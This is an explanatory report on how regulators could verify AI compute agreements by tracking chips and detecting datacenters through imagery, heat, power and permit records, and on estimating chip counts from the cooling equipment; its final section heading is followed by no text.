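# Finding and inspecting datacenters as a second check on AI chips

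## Why look for datacenters if the chips can be tracked?

An AI chip is a specialised processor that companies install in datacenters, often by the thousand, to train and run large AI models. Examples include Nvidia's H100, Google's TPU series and Huawei's Ascend series. Several proposed laws and treaties would limit or license the largest training runs. To enforce such a rule, a national regulator or international body (the "verifier") has to know where the chips are.

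One way to find out where AI chips are is chip tracking, which follows each chip in a register from the factory to the scrapyard. The other is datacenter detection, in which the verifier looks for datacenters through signs such as cooling equipment, power supply and heat, then sends inspectors to see which chips are inside. Most proposals rely mainly on tracking and use detection as a check on it. The case for that check depends on how tracking works and where it can go wrong.

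### Chips, H100-equivalents and megawatts

Training is a long series of small corrections to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A large model has too many weights to fit in one chip's memory, so developers split it across many chips. These chips exchange results after each correction, so the speed of the links between them matters a great deal. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives a link speed of 900 gigabytes per second for the H100, an Nvidia AI chip, compared with 64 for a high-end Nvidia gaming card. That gap is a large part of why rules can target AI chips without covering personal computers.

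The number of chips a training run needs depends on its size, measured in arithmetic operations. By Shavit's figures, training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10^23 operations, which ten H100s could finish in a year at full rated speed. At the same speed, the 1.3 × 10^28 operations Shavit projected for a future model would take 412,000 H100s a year. In practice, training and serving an advanced model typically takes tens of thousands of AI chips, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024).

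Chips differ in speed, so a plain count can mislead. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from a research organisation, converts chip counts into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses the chips' specifications, and their real performance can differ.

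The other recurring unit is the megawatt (MW), which is a million watts. As a round figure, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 MW, or a kilowatt each. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, about what 5,500 American homes use. IT power is the electricity available to the computers alone, without cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI estimates that a whole AI datacenter draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. Scher and Thiergart also cite an improvement in computing per watt of about 1.6 times a year, so a 10 MW site full of new chips holds well over 10,000 H100-equivalents.

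Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts, about 190 times the 10 MW mark. Computing on that scale is easy to notice, but much smaller operations are hard to find.

### Why the verifier needs a complete list

Training a harmless model takes the same hardware as training a dangerous one. The difference is in the code and data, which an outsider cannot see. Shavit's framework was an early attempt to address this problem, and much of the later literature builds on it.

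Shavit's proposal has three parts. First, firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) on the chip would, at random moments, copy the model weights in the chip's memory and store a short fingerprint of them. Second, the datacenter's owner would keep a record of each training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions. When an inspector later examines the chip and reads the fingerprint, the owner must produce a training record that would have led to exactly those weights. Third, supply-chain monitoring would tell the inspector which chips exist and who owns them. Shavit acknowledges that nobody yet has a provably secure way to check the training records.

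The attraction of the scheme is that inspectors need to catch only one chip from a forbidden run. Say an owner has C chips, the run uses n of them, and a chip that took part has stored a fingerprint with probability w. A chip drawn at random then exposes the run with probability

q = (n / C) × w

and s draws all miss with probability (1 − q)^s. To catch the run with probability p, the inspector needs

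s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

draws. Shavit assumes one fingerprint every ten days on average, which makes w about 0.95 over a month. A run the size of GPT-3, squeezed into 30 days, needs about 121 H100s. If the owner has 100,000, a 90% chance of catching it takes about 2,000 draws a month, or 24,300 a year. Larger runs are far easier to catch, because they involve more of the stock. A run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations needs about 49,000 H100s for the month, and some 6,000 draws a year would find it even in a pool of ten million chips. For runs of around 10^25 operations anywhere in the world, Shavit arrived at about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 whom the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employed in 2021.

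All of this arithmetic depends on C. Inspectors can't sample a chip that isn't on the list, so an owner who puts the forbidden run on 49,000 unlisted chips escapes detection no matter how many listed chips the inspectors check.

### How chip tracking works

Shavit's remedy is a directory of chip owners, and later proposals keep its outline while adding detail.

Counting starts at the fab, the factory that prints circuits onto silicon wafers. Cameras on the key machines could record how many wafers pass through. The wafers then travel to other plants, which cut them into chips and package them with memory. Each holder would sign for what it receives, and the most recent holder would be responsible for anything that disappears. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly argues that liability for finished chips gives every company in the chain a reason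 to watch its customers.

Each chip needs an identity that its owner cannot easily change. Manufacturers often already burn a serial number into the chip. Sastry and colleagues mention a stronger option, the physically unclonable function, which gives each device a unique physical fingerprint. When the chip is sold, the register links its identity to the buyer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) proposes also recording where the chip will run and for what declared purpose. Once the buyer installs the chip and reports the building, the building becomes a declared site.

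From then on, the register has to be updated whenever a chip is resold, moved or retired. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a registry with mandatory reports of possession, transfer and decommissioning. Disposal gives owners an obvious way to cheat, since they could report chips as scrap and keep them. Shavit proposes an investigation whenever one owner loses an unusually large number. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the whole chain to the accounting states do for nuclear material, and judges registry systems feasible in the near term.

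Auditors don't need to check every entry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that a datacenter capable of a frontier training run holds so many chips that random audits, from fabs to datacenters, would probably find evidence of diversion.

The scheme is plausible because only a few factories make advanced chips, so it is easier to count chips as they leave the factory than to search datacenters for them. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen fabs in 2023 that could make chips at the 14-nanometre level or finer, which efficient AI training requires. The best chips depend on even fewer suppliers, which Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) list in *How to Catch a GPU*. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging, three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch firm ASML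 alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. By contrast, Scher and Thiergart cite estimates of tens of thousands of datacenters worldwide, of which only a small fraction are likely to hold AI chips.

Tracking on this model is still mostly a proposal. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of the millions of AI chips in use in 2024. In the United States, the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass. The same week, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", must install its Fleet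 Intelligence software, which can report where a processor is. The software covers more than 100,000 processors so far, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, and Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported in January 2026 that the world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents. Processors and H100-equivalents are different units, but the software clearly covers only a small share of the world's AI chips.

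### Where tracking can fail

The most basic gap in tracking is the chips that companies sold before any register existed. Shavit wrote in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use, that many lacked the security features his scheme needs, and that governments might be unable even to locate them. He expected these chips to matter less as newer ones overtook them. Until then, a verifier can't reliably detect training runs small enough to fit on the untracked chips, and the size of run that could escape detection has grown with every year of untracked sales. Epoch AI notes that the stock of chips grows so fast that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of it. A register that opened tomorrow would therefore miss nearly all existing computing power at first, but if growth continues it would cover most of the stock within a few years.

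A census could shrink the gap. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect very high coverage with little effort, because a small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority of these chips in a limited number of large datacenters, and export rules already require them to keep records. That seems right for companies that want to comply, but it is less reassuring about a government that wants to withhold some chips, and on the order of a million chips still have no known owner in public estimates. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* adds that as methods improve for training one model across several sites and on mixed hardware, an evader could add unregistered older chips to a registered cluster and exceed a legal limit unnoticed. The same paper finds a registry especially useful against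 distributed training in general, because training across sites is less efficient and so needs more chips in total.

Smuggling is the failure that has drawn the most political attention. Al Ramiah and colleagues observe that AI chips are portable, are made by the million each year, and have ordinary commercial uses. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a recurring problem in which chips are sold legally abroad and then diverted to China. Someone who checks chips against a register can find that one is not where it should be, but cannot learn from the register where it went.

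False records are harder to spot because no chips appear to be missing. If the first buyer is a front company, the register can list the wrong owner even when every later entry is accurate. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites an allegation that Huawei used this method to get more than two million chips from TSMC, at the point in the supply chain where chips should be easiest to count. A fab could also under-report its output. Sastry and colleagues think this unlikely in practice and suggest ways to catch it, such as putting instruments on the production machines and checking purchases of chipmaking materials.

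Secret production looks like the least pressing danger for now. Sastry and colleagues call chips from a hidden fab "ghost chips", by analogy with guns that have no serial number, and consider it very difficult to make them near the state of the art. Koopmanschap and Barten say a covert fab cannot make frontier AI chips today, given the size and complexity of the plant. They expect this to change if dangerous models come to need less computing power, because simpler chips from a smaller plant would then be enough.

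### What detection adds

Shavit's paper briefly mentions a fallback. After describing the directory, he writes that "as a second layer of assurance" inspectors could discover chips by inspecting datacenters, provided that other signals reveal the datacenters. In an appendix, he adds that if developers learned to do large training runs on ordinary consumer chips, which no register covers, regulators might have to find and monitor datacenters, much as the IAEA looks for undeclared nuclear facilities. This second layer depends on datacenters being detectable, and Shavit offers no evidence on how detectable they are.

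In the first of the procedure's three steps, the verifier detects a site that may hold AI chips, using evidence from outside the register: satellite images, electricity use, building permits and informants. A state can gather some of this evidence without the other side's consent, using methods that arms-control specialists call national technical means.

Inspection comes next, because imagery alone may not reveal whether a site is used for AI. Most large datacenters hold general-purpose computers, as Sastry and colleagues caution. If the search wrongly flags an ordinary building, only a visit or other close evidence can clear it. For an undeclared site, the visit would have to be a challenge inspection, which a suspicious party demands at short notice at a place the other party has not offered.

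Finally, the inspectors compare what they find with the register. In Shavit's protocol for declared sites, the inspector reads a chip's serial number and matches it to the register entry, which confirms that the chip exists and that the owner has not secretly resold it. At an undeclared site, the same check helps distinguish between the failures described above. If the chips are registered in another country, that suggests smuggling or a false buyer, and the register lists the last holder, who must answer for them. If the chips are missing from the register, that suggests they were made before it existed or that a fab hid part of its output. In either case, the verifier learns something that auditing the register alone would not have revealed.

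Looking for datacenters is useful because it fails for different reasons than chip tracking does. Someone cheating would have to both forge the sales records and hide the datacenter, including its cooling plant. Scher and Thiergart nonetheless doubt that a verification regime can rely much on searching for secret datacenters, and would put most of the effort into the chips.

### Three tasks for a verifier

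Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, give the clearest account of detection's role. They derive three tasks from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under control.

The verifier has three tasks. The first is to keep monitored sites compliant. The verifier already knows about the chips there, and uses inspectors, cameras, power measurements and workload checks to ensure that nobody uses them for a forbidden run. The second is to control new chips, so that every chip leaving the fabs ends up at a monitored site. Chip tracking is part of this task. The third is to find existing chips that no one has declared, using datacenter detection, whistleblowers, intelligence work and sales records. Once the verifier finds a site with undeclared chips, it brings them under monitoring or has them dismantled.

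On this account, most existing chips would be declared when an agreement begins, and detection would deal with the rest. If control of new chips then works, no more chips can leak into hidden sites, and the search is needed only at the start. But Koopmanschap and Barten assess technical feasibility, and they say they do not model how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement. If a government keeps the register for its own territory and its rival distrusts it, the rival has reason to keep looking for datacenters long after the agreement takes effect.

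The tasks also differ in what can be done when the preferred method fails. If a verifier cannot tell what a monitored site is doing, the site's power can be cut. If tracking of new chips fails, governments can halt production at a handful of fabs. There is no similar fallback for hidden capacity, because nobody can switch off a site they have not found.

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations and six include satellite surveillance, but they found no assessment of how small a site these methods can detect. This matters more each year because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate of about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later. One of the eight proposals would monitor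 clusters of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s draw roughly 16 kilowatts, about as much as fifteen American homes. A registry can track chips in a cluster of that size as easily as in a large one, but a building with so few chips gives satellite analysts or a power company very little to notice.

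## What signs does an AI datacenter give off?

Almost all the electricity that enters an AI chip becomes heat, because the chip moves nothing and stores almost no energy. The heat passes into the air or liquid flowing past the chip. *Computing at Sea* (2026), a paper on floating and offshore datacenters, estimates that a 100 MW datacenter passes about 85 to 90 MW of heat to its cooling medium. The operator has to move that heat out of the building for as long as the chips run.

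Removing this heat takes bulky machinery. A kilogram of air absorbs about 10 kilojoules as it warms by 10°C, so a 10 MW site cooled by outside air has to blow roughly a tonne of air through its equipment every second. At four datacenters near Phoenix, with capacities from 36 to 169 MW, researchers found that banks of air-cooled condensers discharged air 8 to 14°C hotter than the surroundings. According to Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026), one datacenter can give off more waste heat than 40,000 households.

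Most physical signs of a datacenter come from bringing in large amounts of power and getting the heat out. Other signs come from the paperwork and people needed to build and run it.

### Cooling units, generators and substations

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its database of large AI datacenters, describes three features that together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories. Cooling equipment sits around the building or on its roof, usually as rectangular units with fans on top. Backup generators, mostly diesel, form a row of boxes along the side of the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks. A nearby substation steps down high-voltage power from the grid. In the United States, it usually looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it.

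The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* sets the minimum resolution for recognising this equipment at 50 centimetres, meaning that each pixel covers a 50-centimetre square of ground. That is enough for cooling towers, whose fans can be very large (5.5 metres across at Google's Omaha site). Air-cooled chillers have grids of much smaller fans, which are generally distinct only in images with a resolution finer than 30 centimetres. Generators have no visible fans, which helps analysts tell them from chillers.

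Satellites can photograph a datacenter without the host country's cooperation. Airbus, Vantor and other companies sell satellite images for about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Cloud and smoke can block the view, which is a serious problem in rainy regions.

One feature alone is not enough to identify a datacenter. Factories have substations, hospitals have backup generators and cold stores have large cooling units. A big building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Designs also differ between countries and companies. Substations in China are often inside a plain rectangular building, and those in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates may be indoors too. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors. Amazon's standard datacenter has no obvious fans outside, but according to Epoch AI it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium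 chips, Amazon's own AI processors.

Large datacenters full of ordinary servers also have all three features. AI chips use more power per square metre, so a lot of cooling for the floor area suggests a datacenter has them but doesn't prove it.

Recognising a datacenter is also much easier than searching for one. Epoch AI's analysts found a group of Amazon sites in Madison County, Mississippi, after the *New York Times* reported they were there. The analysts looked for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings with an Amazon datacenter they already knew in Indiana. They sometimes find sites by accident. While looking for part of a Meta datacenter in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably pick out even very large datacenters without some idea of where to look, because the buildings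 can be too generic.

### Construction over time

Satellite images are better for following construction than for watching a finished site, which changes little from the outside. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images with 10-metre pixels. A generator is too small to see at that resolution, but the 100,000-square-metre datacenter that the company Khazna planned in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, would fill about 1,000 pixels.

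The Federation of American Scientists compared Khazna's announcements about its Ajman site with satellite images. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth, so that claim was accurate. On 21 April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the visible metal framework was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the images gave outsiders a reason to doubt the schedule.

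Early in construction, a datacenter can look like any other large building project because the equipment that distinguishes it arrives late. The Federation's list of stages puts cooling and substations after land clearing, foundations, steel, roof and cladding. Before the roof covers them, though, the foundations may show where the rows of computer racks will stand.

### Heat seen from above

A thermal camera measures the temperature of surfaces from the infrared radiation they give off. Proposals for verifying AI agreements often include thermal cameras. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes infrared imaging as particularly promising for finding concealed datacenters, because their heat is difficult to mask. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining infrared images with inspections of suspect sites.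 The published measurements are less encouraging, at least for free satellite data.

*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues, 2026) found that the land surface around datacenters was 2.07°C warmer on average after they opened, with increases ranging from 0.3 to 9.1°C across more than 6,700 data points. The study used 20 years of surface temperatures from NASA's MODIS instruments, on a 500-metre grid, and left out densely built areas. It also reported a rise of 1°C as far as 4.5 km away. If the chips' waste heat caused all this warming, datacenters would be easy to find from orbit.

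The writer Andy Masley argues that the satellites were mostly measuring roofs and car parks, which can be 20°C hotter than grass on a sunny day. A 500-metre grid cell covers 250,000 square metres, so 25,000 square metres of new building and paving would raise its average temperature by 2°C, regardless of what happened inside the building.

Masley also checked whether waste heat could be responsible. Spread evenly over a circle of 1.6 km radius, the heat from a 100 MW datacenter is about 12.5 watts per square metre. An outdoor surface loses at least 10 watts per square metre for each degree it warms. Keeping the ground 1.5°C warmer, as the study's graph suggests at that distance, would therefore take at least 15 watts per square metre, more than the datacenter could supply even if all its heat reached the ground. In practice most of the heat rises or blows away, and Masley estimates the warming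 at 0.02 to 0.05°C. Masley concedes it is puzzling that the temperature in the study jumps when datacenters open instead of climbing during construction. Still, Marinoni and colleagues did not compare datacenters with other new buildings, so their study cannot separate the effect of waste heat from that of new construction.

An investigation in Uruguay by the news outlet Amenaza Roboto, published by the Pulitzer Center, did make that comparison. It studied a 12 MW datacenter in the city of Pando using Landsat, a US satellite programme whose thermal sensor has a resolution of 100 metres, which standard processing refines to 30. The investigation compared the years before construction (2000 to 2013) with the years of operation (2017 to 2025), and used a nearby post office depot and a textile warehouse as controls. The site warmed by 2.1°C relative to its surroundings, of which about 0.2°C was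 a background trend. Of the remaining 1.9°C, 83% came from replacing vegetation with buildings and paving, and 17%, or 0.32°C, came from the servers and their cooling.

The land around the datacenter also stayed almost as warm as the building for the first 150 metres, whereas the land around the warehouses cooled steadily with distance. This is consistent with the Phoenix study, for which researchers drove cars fitted with temperature sensors around the sites. They found that air downwind was on average 0.7 to 0.9°C warmer than air upwind, and up to 2.2°C warmer. They could detect the effect for about 500 metres.

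A satellite can therefore detect the heat from a medium-sized datacenter, but in Pando this took 25 years of images and a site whose location and opening date were already known. A third of a degree would be little help in searching a whole country, because paving over a field causes a much larger change. The Pando figure probably understates how clearly a datacenter can stand out. One of the four server rooms was empty when the journalists visited, and Landsat passes at 10:30 in the morning, when the sun is already heating every roof. At night, sun-warmed surfaces cool while a datacenter keeps giving off heat.

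Sharper thermal images may help more. HotSat-2, a satellite the company SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, fine enough to separate parts of a site. In a sales page titled *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), SatVu tells investors that such images can show when a datacenter starts running and which substation units are under load. Its example is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, which gives off heat much as an AI datacenter does. SatVu also promises monitoring regardless of weather, which seems doubtful because a thermal satellite looking at a cloud-covered region measures the top of the cloud (Alfouly, *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature*, 2026).

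Drones avoid most of the resolution problem. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to work out when a site has started operating and what equipment it has. But the drone has to fly near the building, and a foreign verifier could rarely do that without permission.

### Electricity

Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. A site that size needs large power lines, its own power plant or both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that even public satellite images show the transmission lines that serve comparable industrial plants.

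Utility records add detail that images lack. When xAI was building its Colossus datacenter in Memphis, the local utility published a satellite image marked with the capacity of two substations, 8 MW and a planned 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists saw a third substation about as large as the 150 MW one and inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, which matched the extra power xAI had requested. Where a utility doesn't publish such data, power monitoring requires its cooperation, which a hostile government could refuse, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. Wasil and colleagues suggest espionage as another way to get grid data.

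The verifier would search the records for a high load that stays fairly flat day and night. Aluminium smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines can show the same pattern. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to every site with an unusually high load, including all aluminium smelters, in case someone had secretly converted one into a datacenter. Smaller AI sites can also resemble large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that no external power signature distinguishes a small AI site from these buildings.

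Inspectors cannot tell from a power reading alone whether a site holds AI chips, because a meter measures only how much electricity goes in. A steady 130 MW could supply 100,000 H100s, a bitcoin mine or a cloud company's general-purpose servers. Non-AI datacenters are a particularly common source of confusion. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 of them are above 10 MW worldwide, which they consider a likely undercount. A low reading does not rule out AI chips either, since chips that are switched off or in storage draw almost no power.

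Wasil and colleagues propose converting a datacenter's energy use into an estimate of the computing it has done. The verifier has to know which chips are inside to make this estimate. If computing per watt keeps improving by a factor of 1.6 each year, chips three years newer do about four times as much work on the same power.

Power data is more useful when combined with images. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that a building disguised to look ordinary may still draw an abnormal amount of power, and that a building with normal power use may look unusual. Images can also help distinguish AI datacenters from cryptocurrency mines. A mine can stop during a power cut, so it has less need for the rows of backup generators that Epoch AI looks for.

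### Permits, announcements and other records

Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so in the United States a datacenter normally needs an air-quality permit. The application typically gives the number and capacity of the generators, and often the address, the owner and blueprints. Epoch AI treats total generator capacity as a rough guide to the site's peak power, but warns that some sites have much less backup capacity than the power they use, and that this is increasingly common among the largest AI datacenters.

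Permits are especially useful because companies apply for them before they build. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes how three people spent most of a summer going through state permit databases, company websites, investor filings and local news. In the Texas database, they found 312 pages on a datacenter for Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure project, under the name Longhorn Data Center. Meta had used a holding company called Wildcat LLC for one of its projects. These names can hide the customer, but the company applying still has to describe the generators.

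Plans change after a company files them, and builders do not always follow them, so analysts compare permits with images. The authorities offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines in Memphis, but photographs from a chartered aircraft in spring 2025 showed 35. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. By July it had approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

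Permit files help only where governments publish them. How much they publish varies between American counties and much more between countries. A permit for diesel generators could also be for a hospital or an ordinary datacenter, unless other pages of the application describe the building.

Company statements are the only public source that may name the chips. Crusoe, which is building the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, gave the site's power capacity and number of AI chips in a 2024 report. Elon Musk has posted several times about xAI's two Colossus sites. Companies can exaggerate or, as at Ajman, announce progress too early, and a company with something to hide can stay silent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore also looks for evidence from suppliers, since datacenters need many specialised components besides chips. Wasil and colleagues add customs and financial records.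 A region that imports far more AI chips than its declared sites can use would be worth investigating.

Job advertisements and network traffic might also give clues, though neither is among Wasil and colleagues' ten methods or on Scher and colleagues' list of ways to locate chips. An advertisement for datacenter technicians in a small town narrows the search, but ordinary datacenters hire people with the same skills. Traffic is probably less useful for detecting training, because the heaviest traffic is between chips inside the site. A video-streaming service could easily send out more data than a training site does. Measuring the traffic would also require the network operator's help or a secret tap on the cable.

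### People who know about the site

Building and running a datacenter takes many people, including electricians, cooling technicians, equipment vendors and AI researchers. Any of them might reveal a site that looks ordinary from above, and some could say which chips are inside or what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for checking on other countries, even when a cluster has only 16 H100-equivalents. They expect satellites and power data to help only with far larger clusters.

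Wasil and colleagues suggest encouraging whistleblowers with legal protection, anonymous channels and money. Their model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people shared $83 million in a case against Merrill Lynch over its misuse of customer funds. A state hiding a military project could make it much harder for staff to contact a verifier, so Wasil and colleagues also propose regular interviews in person. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers partly because they assume governments would sign such an agreement only if many people were already worried about AI. But the staff a government picks for a secret site may be much less worried than the agreement's supporters.

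Human sources can be mistaken or dishonest, and a rival could plant a false report to trigger an inspection of a sensitive site. A tip is therefore a reason to check images, power data and purchases, and then perhaps to ask for a visit.

### Which signals need the host state's consent?

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues made an early attempt to sort ten verification methods by the access they require. They counted five as national technical means: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three more are inspections of datacenters, chip factories and AI developers, which the suspected country must allow. The last two, location tracking and automatic reporting by the chips, depend on agreed rules for hardware.

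A single method of detecting datacenters can use some information that requires consent and some that doesn't. In energy monitoring, for example, anyone can buy a picture of a substation, but the meter readings belong to the utility.

| Signal | Available without the host state's consent | Needs the host state's help |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and equipment | Satellite images at 50 cm or finer | Low-level flights over the site |
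| Construction | Free Sentinel-2 images at 10 m | Building plans, visits before the roof goes on |
| Heat | Landsat at 100 m, commercial thermal images at 3.5 m | Thermal drones, sensors on cars |
| Electricity | Satellite images of power lines and substations, stolen grid data | Meter readings and connection records |
| Documents and trade | Published permits and company statements, exporters' sales records | Unpublished permits, local suppliers' records |
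| People | Whistleblowers, spies, accidental leaks | Formal interviews with staff |

A national regulator looking for datacenters on its own territory can use both columns, because it can order utilities and builders to hand over records. A foreign verifier starts with only the first column, and some of those signs depend on the host country's practices. For example, if the host government stopped publishing permits, the verifier would lose one of the best sources on planned sites, even if no buildings were hidden. An agreement could protect some of this access in advance. Wasil and colleagues point to START, the US–Russian nuclear arms treaties, as a model for commitments to exchange data and not to interfere with the other side's remote sensing.

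## How are chips counted from outside the building?

A verifier can estimate how many chips a datacenter can run from satellite images of its cooling equipment, even though the chips themselves are not visible. The cooling system limits how much power the computers can use, and the power limits how many chips can run. Epoch AI has used this reasoning to estimate the size of 99 AI datacenters and publishes its formulas.

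Analysts estimate a datacenter's cooling capacity from its fans, use that to estimate its IT power, and divide the result by the power each chip needs. Each step requires an assumption, and the largest is about which chips the owner has installed.

### From fans to megawatts

The analysts first identify whether the building uses cooling towers, which evaporate water to carry heat away, or air-cooled chillers, which blow air over coils of refrigerant. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted separate formulas for towers and chillers. The formulas predict a unit's capacity from its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans, all of which are visible from above. Each chiller at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for example, has 24 fans.

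The next formula converts cooling into IT power:

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is there because the system also removes heat from power supplies and lights, so its capacity has to exceed the IT power. A further formula gives the power of the whole site:

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE), a standard industry ratio, is the energy a datacenter uses over a period divided by the energy its computers use. Peak PUE compares maximum capacities instead, and Epoch AI expects it to be slightly higher than the average because cooling uses the most power on hot summer days. Google's average PUE in 2025 was 1.09. By default, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for "hyperscalers", companies such as Google and Amazon that run very large computing services, and 1.4 for everyone else. A site with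 100 MW of IT power would therefore need a supply of 120 MW if a hyperscaler runs it, or 140 MW otherwise. Cooling capacity lies between the IT power and the total, so the cooling overhead at a Google site, which is cooling capacity divided by IT power, should be between 1 and 1.2.

The cooling formula works very well for one building at Google's datacenter in Omaha, Nebraska. An image from above shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this, the formula gives 210.5 MW of cooling, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document states how much water the towers can handle, which is 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute equal one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat. The permit therefore implies

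144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

which is within 1% of the estimate from the fans.

Estimating IT power from cooling is harder at Omaha. With an overhead between 1 and 1.2, 210.5 MW of cooling should mean 175 to 210 MW of IT power. But Epoch AI's database entry, *Google Omaha*, lists only 79 MW for each building, and Cleanview puts the first building at 87 MW. The database entry does not explain the gap.

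Spare towers might explain part of the gap between the 210.5 MW of cooling capacity and the listed IT power. At a similar Google site in Iowa, Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* judges that two buildings are close to full capacity because water vapour is coming from five of the seven towers at each. Five-sevenths of 210.5 MW is still 150 MW, nearly twice the listed IT power. The Omaha permit is therefore good evidence that cooling capacity can be estimated from fans, but it doesn't confirm the IT power.

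### From megawatts to chips

With an IT power figure and a type of chip, the analysts can estimate the number of chips:

chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the rated power of one AI chip. The server overhead adds the power used by the rest of the server, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. The IT overhead adds equipment outside the servers, such as the switches that connect them. Epoch AI takes a server overhead of 1.53 and an IT overhead of 1.14 from Nvidia's designs for the GB200 NVL72, a server with 72 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Together, these mean that each watt of chip power requires about 1.74 watts of IT power. Epoch AI uses the same combined factor for servers with other companies' chips, although their overheads may differ.

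Including a peak PUE of 1.4 brings the total to 2.44 watts for each watt of chip power, so the AI chips would use about 41% of the site's power at full load. At a hyperscaler's site with a peak PUE of 1.2, the total would be 2.1 watts.

Each building at Abilene, for example, has 103 MW of IT power. A B200 in one of these servers is rated at about 1.2 kW, so with the overheads it needs 1.2 × 1.53 × 1.14, or about 2.1 kW. Dividing 103 MW by 2.1 kW gives about 49,000 chips, close to the 50,000 that Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* assumes for the first building.

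The last step is to convert the chips to H100-equivalents by dividing their total operations per second by the H100's peak rate of 1.979 × 10^15. Omaha's total of 3.93 × 10^20 comes to about 199,000 H100-equivalents.

Estimates at this stage can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Nvidia normally advertises chip speeds "with sparsity", a technique that skips some of the arithmetic and doubles the rated speed. Epoch AI halves these figures because, as far as it knows, most frontier training runs don't use sparsity. Chip names are also confusing. Strictly, a GB200 is a module containing two B200 chips, but a company that reports 50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips usually means 50,000 B200s. Someone who took the name literally would estimate twice the site's actual computing power.

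When a company discloses the number and type of its chips, analysts can reverse the calculation and work out the IT power from the chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* describes this as more reliable than counting cooling units, but harder because companies seldom publish the figures.

### How wrong the estimates can be

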